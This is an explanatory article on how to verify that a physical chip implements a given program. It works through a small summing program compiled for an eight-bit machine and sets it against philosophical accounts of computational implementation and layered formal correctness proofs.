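# Verifying that a physical computer implements a given program

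## Background: from transistors to source code

A physical computer implements a program if, as it runs, it carries out what the program's text prescribes. Verifying this means finding evidence or a proof that it does. This is difficult because the program consists of statements about numbers, conditions and repetition, while an instrument attached to the machine measures voltages and times. Philosophers ask a version of the same question, which is how a physical object can perform a computation that mathematics defines in the abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the problem of computational implementation.

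Engineers connect source code to transistors through a stack of layers. *The Grand Tour*, a draft chapter of Nisan and Schocken's textbook *The Elements of Computing Systems*, follows these layers from a video game down through compiler, machine language, registers and logic gates to transistors, where it stops because "that's where computer science ends and physics starts". It presents each layer as both a description of what people working above it can rely on and a specification that people working below it have to meet. A verifier has to consider every interface between layers, since the claim that the computer implements the program can fail at any of them.

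### The hardware

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on its control terminal determines whether current can flow between two other terminals. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Computation Structures* (2017), an undergraduate course on digital hardware, gives the switching point of a modern n-channel transistor as around 0.5 volts. Above that voltage, the electric field draws enough electrons together under the control terminal to form a conducting channel, which is absent at lower voltages. A p-channel transistor instead conducts when its control voltage is low.

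Chips use a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. A logic gate is a circuit whose output bit depends in a fixed way on its input bits. The simplest is the inverter, which has a p-channel transistor between the power supply and the output wire, and an n-channel transistor between the output wire and ground. A single input controls both transistors. A low input connects the output to the supply, making it high, and a high input connects it to ground, making it low. The NAND gate, as introduced by MIT OpenCourseWare, instead has two p-channel transistors in parallel on the supply side and two n-channel transistors in series on the ground side, so its output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Enough NAND gates, suitably connected, can compute any fixed function of bits, such as adding two eight-bit numbers.

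Gates of this kind have no memory, so a computer also needs flip-flops. Nand2Tetris' *Sequential Logic*, a chapter from the course that accompanies Nisan and Schocken's textbook, defines the flip-flop by the equation out(t) = in(t − 1), which means that its output in each clock cycle is its input from the previous cycle. A register adds a "load" wire. When load is 1, the register takes in a new value, and otherwise it keeps the old one. Eight one-bit registers together hold a number from 0 to 255. A memory is a long row of registers with circuitry that selects one by its number, or address.

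The clock makes it possible to describe a computer as a series of steps. Signals from near and distant parts of a chip reach the adder at different times, and until the last ones arrive, its output is what the textbook calls "garbage." Designers therefore make the clock cycle slightly longer than the slowest signal's travel time, so that registers store only settled values. Voltages vary between ticks, so the description in bits holds only at the ticks.

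The instruction set, the layer above the registers, defines the operations that a processor offers to software and the effect of each. RISC-V's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* is a small instruction set in real use. It has 40 instructions, 32 registers of 32 bits each, and a program counter, which is a register that holds the address of the current instruction. The ADD instruction writes the low 32 bits of a sum into a register and ignores any overflow. A branch instruction compares two registers and, depending on the result, either jumps to another address or continues to the next instruction.

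The instruction, not the register, determines whether a register's bits are treated as a signed number, an unsigned number or a row of yes-or-no flags. Eight bits that are all 1 stand for 255 when read as unsigned and for −1 under the usual signed reading, so one of RISC-V's two "branch if less than" instructions can branch when the other, given the same bits, does not.

### The software

Machine code is the stored bits that the processor reads as instructions. Nand2Tetris calls machine language "the fine line where hardware and software meet". The distinction matters for verification too, because verifying hardware requires quite different evidence from verifying software. Hardly anyone writes machine code by hand. An assembler converts short mnemonics such as ADD into bits, nearly one for one. A compiler does the larger job of translating source code, the text a programmer writes in a language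 such as C, into machine code.

Judging whether a translation is correct requires knowing what the source text means independently of any particular machine. A language's semantics defines that meaning through precise rules for what each construct does. In one common style of semantics, the rules describe how each construct changes a state, which consists of the current value of every variable and the point that execution has reached. The assignment s := s + n evaluates s + n in the current state, sets s to the result and leaves every other variable unchanged. A while loop evaluates its condition. If the condition is true, the body runs and the condition is evaluated again; if it is false, execution continues after the loop.

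The C standard's clause *Program execution* describes an abstract machine "in which issues of optimization are irrelevant". A compiler may emit code that works quite differently from this machine, provided that the program's observable behavior, as the standard defines it, is the same.

### A program that sums numbers

The example throughout is a small program that takes a whole number n, zero or greater, and adds up the numbers from n down to 1.

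```
s := 0
while n > 0:
    s := s + n
    n := n - 1
output s
```

For the machine, suppose a processor with two eight-bit registers, A and B, a program counter and seven instructions. An instruction occupies one byte, or eight bits. The first three bits select the operation, and the last five hold an address if the operation needs one. The input arrives in A. A compiler might then produce this:

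| Address | Stored byte | Mnemonic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000000 | CLR B | B becomes 0 |
| 1 | 00100101 | JZ A, 5 | if A holds 0, go to address 5 |
| 2 | 01000000 | ADD B, A | B becomes the low eight bits of B + A |
| 3 | 01100000 | DEC A | A becomes A − 1 |
| 4 | 10000001 | JMP 1 | go to address 1 |
| 5 | 10100000 | OUT B | output B |
| 6 | 11000000 | HALT | stop |

The machine contains only the second column. The loop translates "while" using the method in Nisan and Schocken's *Machine Language*. It tests the opposite of the condition, jumps past the body if the test succeeds, and ends the body with a jump back to the test. Since n cannot be negative, the opposite of n > 0 is n = 0, so the loop tests whether the register holds 0.

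The machine starts with 3 in A. Here is its state each time it reaches address 1, next to the source program's state each time it reaches its own test.

| Arrival at the test | Source n | Source s | Register A | Register B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 0 | 00000011 | 00000000 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 00000010 | 00000011 |
| 3rd | 1 | 5 | 00000001 | 00000101 |
| 4th | 0 | 6 | 00000000 | 00000110 |

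On the fourth arrival A holds 0, so the machine jumps to address 5 and outputs 00000110, which is 6. The semantics of the source program also gives 6. However, the machine executes 15 instructions up to and including the output, while the source program takes 12 steps (one initial assignment, four tests, six assignments in the loop and the output). The three extra instructions are the jumps back, which have no separate statement in the source.

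### What compilation discards

The seven bytes do not contain the names s and n, or any sign that the values are whole numbers rather than, say, character codes. The "while" has become a test and two jumps, which a programmer using "go to" statements would also have produced. Even whether a byte is an instruction depends on how the machine uses it. The byte 01100000 is DEC A when the processor executes it and the number 96 when the processor adds it to something.

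Some of this loss occurs in assembly, the simplest step. Nand2Tetris' *Assembler Tutorial* uses a similar program that sums the numbers from 1 to 100. The assembler drops the program's comments, turns the variables i and sum into memory locations, and generates no code for the label LOOP. Compilers for higher-level languages lose more. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda et al., 2026) also lists the loss of function names and much of the type information, and notes that data structures may survive only as memory accesses and offset calculations.

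The output of decompilers, tools that work back from machine code to a higher-level program, gives an idea of what is left of the source code after compilation. In *How decompilers work*, Zapart compiled a short recursive function with parameters m and n and ran the result through a decompiler he had written with a friend. The recovered function had no parameter list, its variables had names such as var_0 and temp_2, and the library routine for printing appeared as unknown_function. The output of standard tools has similar gaps. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) mentions placeholder types such as undefined4, invented names such as uVar1, and code full of "goto".

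A compiler may remove a loop altogether. Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, gave two widely used C compilers a function almost identical to the summing program, except that it adds only the numbers below its input v. GCC kept a loop but made it add two numbers per pass, using the identity x + (x + 1) = 2x + 1. Clang replaced the loop with code that checks that v is positive and then evaluates a formula that simplifies to v(v − 1)/2, using the same small number of instructions however large v is. A verifier who searched Clang's machine code for the programmer's loop would not find it, even though the code is a correct translation.

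One source program can compile to many different pieces of machine code, and many source programs can also compile to the same one. In Godbolt's *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025), four differently written functions for adding x and y, one with a loop and one that calls itself, all compile to the same single ADD instruction. *SoK* (2026), a review of attempts to recover source code with language models, attributes the difficulty of that task to the fact that many source programs can compile to the same machine code. A verifier can hope to show that the bits agree with a given source program, but not that this program is the one somebody originally wrote, because other source programs will always agree with the same bits.

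### The same bits under different specifications

Do the seven bytes compute the sum, then? That depends on what the source language means by a whole number.

Suppose first that it has its ordinary arithmetic meaning, with no upper limit. For n = 22 the sum is 253, which fits in eight bits, and the machine is right. For n = 23 the sum is 276, which does not fit. Register B goes from 23 to 45 to 66, and reaches 255 after the machine adds 7. Adding 6 would make 261, but B keeps only the low eight bits, which are 5. Adding 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 then brings B to 20, so the machine outputs 20, which is 276 − 256. Every larger input also gives a wrong answer, because the true sum is above 255, the largest number an eight-bit register can hold. Of the 256 inputs that fit in A, the machine gets 23 right (0 to 22) and 233 wrong.

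Now suppose that the source language's rules make integers wrap at 256, so that 255 + 1 is 0. Then 20 is the correct answer for n = 23, and the machine agrees with the source for every input from 0 to 255, because the source's addition and the machine's ADD are now the same operation, as are the two subtractions. If A matches n and B matches s when the machine reaches the test, they will still match the next time it reaches the test.

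Both readings are reasonable. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* explains that unsigned integers in C reliably wrap around, while signed integer overflow leads to "undefined behavior", which means the program may do anything, and the misbehaviour can even come before the overflow. If the summing program's language made results above 255 undefined behavior, then an output of 20, an output of 7 and a crash would all be acceptable for n = 23.

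The machine does exactly the same thing in all three cases, so no measurement of it could reveal which reading is right. Anyone who claims that it implements a program therefore has to specify the semantics as well as the program.

### What a verifier has to establish

The claim that a particular physical chip carries out the summing program with integers that wrap at 256 could be false in several independent ways.

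The hardware might not do what the instruction set prescribes. For example, a fault could hold the top bit of the adder's output at 0. The machine would still output 6 for n = 3, and its output would be correct up to n = 15, where the sum is 120. For n = 16, it would output 8 instead of 136.

The chip might also work correctly but hold the wrong bits. If the last bit of the byte at address 1 were flipped, the byte would become 00100100, and the machine would instead jump to address 4 when A reached 0. The instruction there would send it back to address 1 with A still 0, so it would loop forever and output nothing.

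Finally, even if the chip works correctly and holds exactly the seven bytes in the table, those bytes might not implement the source program. For example, they fail for n = 23 if the program's integers have no upper limit. Whether the bytes implement the program is a mathematical question, because the instruction set and the source language both have exact rules. But what the circuit does and which bits it holds are facts about one physical object, so somebody has to measure or inspect it, or trust whoever built and loaded it.

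## Stating the claim: when does a machine implement a program?

A chip's voltages vary continuously, while the summing program's values of n and s change from one step to the next. To check whether the chip carries out the program, a verifier needs a rule, called a state map, that assigns program states to physical states.

The obvious state map for the example machine converts the voltage on each register wire into a bit, with high as 1 and low as 0, and then takes the number in register A as n and the number in register B as s. It assigns no program state to the unsettled voltages between clock ticks.

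### The square that must commute

Let f be the state map, P the change that physics makes to the machine over some stretch of time, and δ a step of the program. For every physical state p that the machine can reach and that f decodes, the claim requires

f(P(p)) = δ(f(p)).

The verifier can let the machine run and then decode the result, or decode the machine's initial state and then take the program step. If both routes give the same result, mathematicians say that the square they form commutes.

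```
n = 2, s = 3   -- one pass of the loop -->   n = 1, s = 5
      ^                                            ^
      | decode                                     | decode
      |                                            |
voltages now   -- four instructions ------>   voltages later
```

When the machine runs on input 3 and reaches the test for the second time, its registers hold 00000010 and 00000011, which decode to n = 2 and s = 3. One pass of the program's loop changes these values to n = 1 and s = 5. The machine executes four instructions and ends with 00000001 and 00000101, which also decode to n = 1 and s = 5.

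If the starting states match and the square commutes at every state the machine can reach, then the states still match after any number of steps, because each square starts where the previous one ends. Proving that the square commutes in general therefore covers runs of every length.

In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) take the same square from experimental physics. A physicist might use a theory to predict how a model of a rubidium atom will evolve, let the atom itself evolve in the laboratory, and then compare the prediction with a description of the atom's final state. The two need only agree to within some tolerance ε, which depends on the purpose. A student's exercise allows a larger ε than a search for the Higgs boson. In a digital machine, most of the tolerance is in the state map, which decodes a whole range of voltages as 1, so the decoded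 bits can be compared exactly.

Horsman and colleagues also insist that the bottom corners of the square are physical objects, not descriptions of them, so a proof alone can't establish that the square commutes.

### Steps that do not line up

Machine code rarely matches its source step for step, so treating a pass of the loop as one step was a convenience. GCC's version of the loop adds two numbers per pass, so it completes only about half as many passes as the source program. A simulation relation handles this by stating which machine states correspond to which program states and ignoring whatever happens in between.

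For the summing program, let a machine state correspond to a program state when the program counter holds 1, the program is at its test, A holds n and B holds s. The verifier has to show that the machine and the program reach a pair of corresponding states from the same input. It must also show that, from any such pair, they either reach another pair or both finish, producing the same outputs on the way.

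With integers that wrap at 256, there are two cases. If A is 0, the machine jumps to address 5 and outputs B, while the program leaves its loop and outputs s, the same number. If A is not 0, the machine adds A to B, keeps the low eight bits, lowers A by 1 and jumps back. The program replaces s by s + n, wrapped at 256, and n by n − 1, so the registers and variables match again. These two cases cover all 256 inputs without any test runs.

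If the integers have no upper limit, the second case fails as soon as s + n exceeds 255. For input 23, the relation shows that the error occurs at the step that adds 6, which the wrong output of 20 would not show.

The definition must also require progress. The machine with one flipped bit loops for ever once A reaches 0, and each time it returns to address 1, its state still corresponds to the program's last test. If the definition allowed the machine to keep moving while the program stayed at the same step, this machine would satisfy it without ever producing an output. The verifier therefore has to show that the machine can't run for ever without the program advancing. It is usually enough to find a number that falls with every pass through the loop, such as the content of A in the correct machine.

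A machine implements a program only if the program allows everything the machine does. The program may also allow behavior that the machine never produces. For example, where overflow is undefined behavior, the program allows any outcome, and the machine produces one of them.

How much of the machine's internal behavior has to match the program's is a choice. Clang's translation evaluates a formula instead of running a loop, so it has no intermediate sums for a relation to match. It is a correct implementation if only the output counts. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) distinguishes two standards for comparing formal models of computation. Two models are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same method. Clang's code meets only the weak standard, which is enough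 for somebody who just wants the sum. A claim that a machine runs a particular algorithm requires internal states to match as well. Whether timing counts is also a choice. Under a specification that treats timing as observable, a machine can fail by giving correct answers too late.

### Maps are cheap

So far the claim has required only that some state map exists, which is far too weak a requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the simple mapping account and traces it to papers the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s.

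A rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3. If T and T + 2 stand for 0, and T + 1 and T + 3 stand for 1, the rock runs through 0101, the sequence that a NOT gate produces when its output feeds back into its input. Every state that decodes to 0 is followed by one that decodes to 1, and vice versa, so all the squares commute.

In 1988 Putnam used this kind of trick to prove the theorem that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. An open system is one exposed to its surroundings.

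The proof, in Sprevak's presentation, starts with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock over some interval of time. The rock's complete physical state includes the condition of every particle in it. Gravity, radiation and other outside influences keep changing that state, and Putnam argues that some of them act as clocks, so that the rock never returns to exactly the same state. Its history is therefore a path without loops. We can divide this path into four stretches, r1 to r4, and define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", so that the rock goes through A, B, A, B. The path must not loop because a state that occurred twice might have to count as A at one time and as B at another.

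Putnam's groupings join separate stretches with "or". Sprevak points out that respectable physical states have the same form, including those of ordinary computers, where many different signals in different places can amount to the same computational state. The use of "or" therefore doesn't by itself rule out Putnam's groupings, and any objection to them has to be more specific.

The recipe also lets us say that the rock adds. On input 3, the summing program reaches its test with (n, s) equal to (3, 0), (2, 3), (1, 5) and (0, 6). If we label the four stretches with these pairs, the rock counts as having computed 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, but whoever writes the labels must already know the sum.

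Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, describes a more general recipe, which needs only as many kinds of physical state as the model has states. The recipe is to pair the two sets of states one to one and define a transition between two physical states wherever the model has a transition between their partners. The two structures then match by construction, but defining a transition does not make a rock undergo it. Showing that the rock passes through the states in this order requires something like Putnam's slicing, which covers only the run that actually took place.

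John Searle made the point informally, using a wall as his example. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, so some pattern of events in it should have the same structure as a word processor. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, observes that Searle asserted this without proving it. The philosopher Jack Copeland later supplied a proof, and then rejected the simple mapping account it depends on.

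### One gate, two functions

The rock needs a contrived map, but even a properly built circuit can be interpreted in more than one way. One example is a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Read with high = 1 | Read with high = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
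| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

This is an AND gate if high means 1, and an OR gate (whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1) if high means 0. Both readings are simple and hold for every input, so any argument against the rock's map will probably not rule out either one.

The same thing happens with numbers. Reducing Suffering, the website of the essayist Brian Tomasik, describes a device that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010. Read normally, it has computed 1 + 1 = 2. Read from right to left, it has turned 8 and 8 into 4, and with 0 and 1 exchanged, 14 and 14 into 13. Similarly, the summing machine's run from 3 to 6 becomes a run from 252 to 249 if high and low are exchanged. The verifier can't discover which reading is correct by taking better measurements, because the voltages are the same under every reading.

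### Whether physics can single out one computation

In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) ask whether physical facts alone could determine which computation a system performs. They start from an example of Putnam's, in which a system changes state every minute from 12:00 to 12:07. Assigning 1 and 0 alternately to its eight states gives the output 10101010, while assigning 1 to the first four and 0 to the last four gives 11110000 for the same history.

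Their explanation comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates large-scale properties such as temperature to the motion of particles. A system has one exact state at any moment, but there are infinitely many ways to group exact states by what they have in common. A thermometer responds to one grouping and a voltmeter to another. For Hemmo and Shenker, a computation is a match between the way the exact state evolves and some grouping of states. Putnam chooses a grouping to fit what the rock already does, whereas chip designers usually choose the grouping first and then build a machine whose behavior fits it.

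Hemmo and Shenker argue that a computer's surroundings don't determine which grouping of its physical states defines the computation, because the states of the surroundings can also be grouped in many ways. A screen or a printer responds to the computer's voltages and not to the motions of its individual atoms, but this favors the voltages only if we have already chosen which property of the screen or printer matters. Electromagnetic forces may link one property of the computer to one property of its environment, while gravity links a different pair. Using a further environment to justify the choice repeats the problem. Hemmo and Shenker end this regress by proposing that a certain physical property of the observer's brain is identical with the observer's experience, and that this fixes which computation the observer sees.

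A verifier doesn't need that thesis. The regress is a problem for anyone who wants the physical facts alone to determine a single computation. If a buyer's contract specifies that more than 2 volts on pin 4 means 1, the buyer has already chosen the grouping, and whether the chip behaves accordingly is an ordinary physical question. Hemmo and Shenker do make it seem very unlikely that measuring an unknown machine, however thoroughly, would by itself reveal the one program it is running. They assume the simple mapping account for the sake of argument, but they also cite work showing that some systems implement several computations even under stricter accounts.

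### Restrictions on the map

Most philosophers have responded to Putnam and Searle by restricting the state maps that count.

Copeland objects to the rock's map because somebody chose the computation first and then divided up the rock to fit it. In his view, a genuine description requires identifying the physical states first, then fixing the map and keeping it unchanged while the machine produces further states. This is sound experimental practice, since a map fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong. It is less convincing as a definition, because an engineer who works out the map of an unfamiliar chip after watching it run may still have found the right one. A sensible way to test a map made after the run is to check whether it keeps working on new runs.

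#### Counterfactual conditions

Putnam's construction concerns only what the rock did, but a computer is also supposed to behave correctly in situations that never arise. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose account of implementation is Sprevak's main subject, therefore adds two requirements. The transitions must be reliable, so that one extra photon would not disrupt them. They must also include transitions that happen not to occur. For example, an adder must be able to give the right answer to sums it never receives. The warming rock fails because a rock at temperature T in the evening may not warm to T + 1.

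Chalmers himself later showed that this doesn't settle the matter, though for a time it seemed to. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Take an automaton in which state A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A, and assign its states to those of the system as follows.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
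|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

Suppose the dial is actually at 1. The system goes through A, B, A, B and never enters C. But if the dial had been at 2, the system would have started in C and gone on to A, as the automaton prescribes. More dial positions cover more states, and a wristwatch inside the rock would be enough for this construction.

Inputs and outputs help more, provided that the specification defines them physically. A wall does not implement a word processor, because it does not take keystrokes or produce text on a screen. But a weaker triviality result still holds. If we can freely choose how to map a system's internal physical states to an automaton's states, then any system that implements one automaton with a given input-output behavior also implements every other automaton with that behavior. This is harmless for a verifier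 interested only in outputs, but correct outputs plus a freely chosen internal map are no evidence about how the machine computes them.

#### Causes and components

Another proposal is that each physical state must cause the next. The rock fails this test too, because the sun causes the warming. Schweizer thinks the condition excludes too much. Alan Turing's 1936 paper originally modeled computation as a person following instructions with pencil and paper. The successive configurations on the page are a computation, but none causes the next. The person's understanding of the instructions does that, and nobody can trace it in physical terms. One could answer that the computing system includes both the person and the page, so the causes are inside it, although they may still look nothing like the program. The objection has little force for chips, where the voltages in one register help determine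 those in the next.

Chalmers replaces the automaton's single state with a list of part-states and requires a separate part of the machine for each. In the summing machine, A, B and the program counter would have to be distinct pieces of hardware, and the new content of each would have to depend on the old contents in the prescribed way. The rock does not meet this requirement, because a slice of its history contains no piece that is register A.

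Sprevak shows that writing an automaton's state as a list of part-states does not by itself avoid Putnam's argument. A formula can encode any list of numbers as a single number, for instance by using them as exponents of successive primes, so that (2, 3) becomes 2² × 3³ = 108 and the next pair, (1, 5), becomes 2 × 3⁵ = 486. The automaton with a list of part-states is then an ordinary automaton in different notation, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Any protection from the argument must come from the requirement that the part-states belong to separate physical parts.

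That demand fits real computers imperfectly. Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* discusses virtual memory, in which a program's memory location keeps its address while the data moves to a different physical place. A strict rule that each memory location must correspond to a single physical place would exclude virtual memory. Sprevak adds that a plain list of part-states loses distinctions that matter in other designs, such as the one between a Turing machine's tape, which holds data, and its head, which controls what happens to the data. One can add such distinctions by hand, but different designs need different additions, and the general theory gradually turns into a collection of special ones.

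#### What the exact state may reveal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter proposal, Anderson and Piccinini's (2024) robust mapping account. Every computational state must be represented by physical states, and the physical transitions must match the computational ones. The new condition is that an observer would learn neither more nor less about the course of the computation from the exact physical state than from the computational state.

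An observer can learn too much from the rock's temperature. The computational state 0 could be the first 0 or the second, but an observer who knows the temperature T can tell which. Chalmers's clock and dial has the same problem, because an observer can learn too much from the clock reading. In a well-made chip, knowing which of two voltages is present, when both count as low, should not help an observer predict the next bits.

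"Should" matters here because a real wire may keep a slight trace of its previous voltage, and a chip warms up as it runs. Without exceptions, the condition might disqualify ordinary computers, so it probably needs a tolerance, as the square does.

#### Simplicity and the decoder's work

The rock's map also looks far more complicated than the chip's. One short rule about high and low voltages covers every register of the chip at every tick, while the rock's map seems to need a new entry for every stretch of history. Millhouse (2019), whom the encyclopedia cites, accordingly favors maps that minimize the length of the shortest program that turns the physical description into the computational one. Tomasik suggests weighting each map in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is that length in bits. Ten extra bits would then divide a map's weight by 1024.

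Tomasik also notes that, under a very simple map, any object implements an automaton that moves from one state to a second and does nothing else. The map assigns everything before noon to the first state and everything after noon to the second. So simplicity is of little use for deciding whether something computes at all. It is better suited to comparing maps that link the same machine to the same program over the same runs.

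Even a short map can make the rock appear to implement the summing program when the rock does none of the summing. For example, the map could take the number of minutes since the start, run the summing program for that many steps, and report the result. This map is hardly longer than the summing program, and its length does not grow with the length of the run. The amount of computation it does reveals the problem, because the map computes the sum and uses the rock only to tell the time.

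That suggests limiting the decoder's computing work rather than its length. Encoding the input and decoding a state should each take little computation, and the amount should not increase with the difficulty of the problem. An equivalent check is to replace the machine with a clock. If the decoder still produces the answers, the machine was not needed.

The boundary is vague for small machines. The summing machine has only 256 inputs, so a decoder could contain a table of all 256 answers and look one up in almost no time. A verifier therefore has to check what the decoder contains as well as how long it takes. Some legitimate decoders also do substantial computation, such as decompressing a file or decrypting a message, but this doesn't mean that a machine with encrypted output computes nothing. The verifier can treat decryption as a separate program with its own specification, and judge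 the machine by the encrypted output it was meant to produce.

#### Purpose and use

None of the conditions on maps gives a satisfying account of error. On a pure mapping account, the chip whose adder has its top output bit stuck at 0 flawlessly implements some other program. On the mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of computing, so the faulty chip can be described as miscomputing. The encyclopedia counts this as an advantage. But the mechanistic account needs an explanation of where functions come from. For a manufactured chip, a design document is usually enough.

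Horsman and colleagues argue that the missing condition is use. On their definition, a machine computes when something uses its behavior to find out how an abstract process would turn out. This requires a "computational entity", which need not be human or conscious, to represent the abstract problem in the machine and read the result back. The rock therefore doesn't compute 3 + 2 + 1, because nobody is using it to find the sum, and nobody could. This definition makes whether a machine computes depend on more than the machine itself. Horsman and colleagues accept this, and it seems to matter little for verification, since there is always somebody who wants the machine to do something.

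*Implementation as Resemblance*, a draft paper from 2020, puts physical features into the description of the computation instead of restricting maps. Turing's machines, for example, have a tape and a head that moves along it, and engineers describe processors even more specifically. A machine implements the description to a degree, scored as the number of features they share, minus the number the machine lacks, minus the number it has in excess. This score is too weak a standard of correctness, because a chip with hundreds of the right features and one wrong instruction would still score very well.

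### Computation relative to an observer or a context

Schweizer draws the opposite conclusion. He keeps the liberal mapping account and denies that there is any deep fact about what a system computes. On his view, we adopt a "computational stance" toward an object when doing so is useful. It is very useful for a desktop computer, because we can predict what the machine will do next far better from its program than from a description of its physics, but hardly useful for a stone. He considers even discrete states a convenient fiction, since the underlying voltages are continuous. He also calls the map normative, meaning that it sets an external standard for the device.

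Verification is still possible if computation is conventional. The normative part of this view describes quite well what a verifier does, which is to check a chip against a specification that people chose and the chip can fail to meet. Once people have settled the convention, whether the chip complies no longer depends on what they agree.

Curtis-Trudel reaches a milder view through an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. How many things are in a pile of playing cards depends on whether you count cards (52) or packs (one), but that doesn't make counting trivial. Curtis-Trudel argues that implementation is similar. A system implements a program only relative to a way of labelling its states, but relative to a given labelling, the claim that it does so is substantial. Putnam's theorem changes the labelling each time it changes the automaton, and if the labelling is held fixed, the rock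 no longer implements every automaton.

The disagreement matters more when nobody can choose the labelling. Tomasik asks which physical systems have emotions. He assumes that emotions depend on computations, and he holds that no objective fact settles which computation a system is running. He illustrates this with five gas molecules, giving each molecule's position a suitable meaning at each of three moments so that together they "implement" three successive configurations of a small Turing machine. He therefore considers all interpretations at once, taking a system's moral value to be the sum of the values of the computations it could be running, each weighted by the plausibility of that interpretation. Simplicity, reliability and correct behavior in circumstances that did not arise all increase the weight.

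For Chalmers, a real implementation has to meet these last two conditions. Tomasik objects with the example of a program that runs on one particular input. Someone could replace its variables with the values they take on that input and delete every branch that the run does not use. The shortened program performs roughly the same operations, yet on Chalmers's account it might be less conscious. The example is much less puzzling in verification. The shortened program is a correct replacement for the original on that one input and perhaps on no other, and a verifier should say so. A verifier also does not have to average over interpretations, because the person making the claim can commit to one.

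### What to fix beforehand

That commitment has to cover more than the program's text. Rescorla points out that the signs in a program have no inherent meaning and place no conditions on a machine until an accepted interpretation turns them into instructions. He reduces a model of computation to a set of possible states, a set of inputs, a function that gives the next state for each state and input, and sometimes a starting state. If a program leaves any of these unspecified, as many do with the location of memory, someone has to stipulate it.

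A complete claim for the summing chip might read like this. The program is the five lines of source code, with integers that wrap at 256. The observable behavior is the input byte and the single output byte that follows it. The output must appear within a second, but timing otherwise doesn't count. The state map covers eight named input pins and eight named output pins, each set ordered from the highest bit to the lowest. At the clock tick, a voltage above 2 volts decodes as 1 and one below 0.8 volts as 0. Voltages in between decode to nothing, and an output in that range is a failure. If the claim extends to the method, the map also covers registers A and B each time execution reaches the test.

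The claim covers all inputs from 0 to 255, including those that nobody will ever enter. It also needs limits on operating conditions, for example a supply of 4.75 to 5.25 volts, a temperature of 0 to 70 degrees Celsius and a stated maximum clock speed. Without such limits, the counterfactual requirement would be impossible to meet, because every chip fails if it gets hot enough. How electrical noise affects the chip within those limits is a question for physics.

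All of this should be written down before anyone takes a measurement. A verifier who can still adjust the voltage threshold, the order of the pins or the meaning of "+" after seeing the results can make many faulty chips pass. Choosing the compiler or source language afterwards has the same effect, because the definition of a sufficiently odd language can hide the answer, just as a mapping from a rock's physical states to a program's states can.

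## The complete proof when every layer is known

Suppose a verifier has a written claim about the summing chip and also everything its designers had: the circuit design, the definition of the instruction set, the seven bytes, the source program and the rules of its language. The verifier can then prove that a circuit of that design gives the right output for every input. To do this, the verifier proves a theorem about each pair of neighboring layers and then joins the theorems into one. A proof in one piece would be hopeless, because even a single pass of the loop changes the voltage on a great many wires.

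### A chain for the summing program

For simplicity, we assume the processor spends two clock cycles on every instruction, one to fetch its byte from memory and one to execute it. The proof then has four parts.

| Layers | What the verifier proves |
|---|---|
| Circuit design and instruction set | Every two clock cycles change the registers and the program counter exactly as the instruction set prescribes for one instruction. |
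| Instruction set and stored bytes | The seven bytes decode to the seven instructions in the listing, and no instruction overwrites them. |
| Machine code and source program | Whenever the program counter reaches 1, A holds n and B holds s. After the loop, the machine outputs s. |
| Source program and specification | If N is the input, s + n(n + 1)/2 has the same remainder as N(N + 1)/2 on division by 256 at every test. |

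The last line holds because each pass of the loop adds n to s and removes n from the remaining sum. For input 3, s plus the remaining sum is 0 + 6, 3 + 3, 5 + 1 and 6 + 0 at successive tests of the loop condition. When n reaches 0, s holds the whole sum.

Together, the four parts prove that if a circuit of this design starts with the seven bytes at addresses 0 to 6, 0 in the program counter and N in register A, then it outputs the remainder of N(N + 1)/2 on division by 256 and nothing else. Neither the instruction set nor the source program appears in this theorem. A verifier who wants to show that the chip implements the source program, and not just that it computes the sums correctly, should leave out the table's last line and keep the program and its semantics in the theorem.

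The same proof can also show whether the machine meets the one-second deadline. For input N, the machine executes 4N + 3 instructions up to and including the output, so the slowest input, 255, takes 1,023 instructions, or 2,046 clock cycles. The machine meets the deadline if its clock runs at 2,046 cycles per second or faster, so the claim must specify a minimum clock speed as well as a maximum.

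### Why the theorems join

We say that a circuit state matches a source state when some instruction-set state matches both. Suppose a circuit state c matches a source state p through an instruction-set state m, and one pass of the loop takes the source program from p to p′. By the machine-code theorem, four instructions take the machine from m to a state m′ that matches p′. By the processor theorem, eight clock cycles take the circuit from c to a state c′ that matches m′. Then c′ matches p′, so the combined relation is also a simulation relation.

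This argument does not depend on the number of layers. The compiler for CakeML, a programming language designed for verification, uses 12 intermediate languages on the way to machine code. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) explains how the proofs about them fit together.

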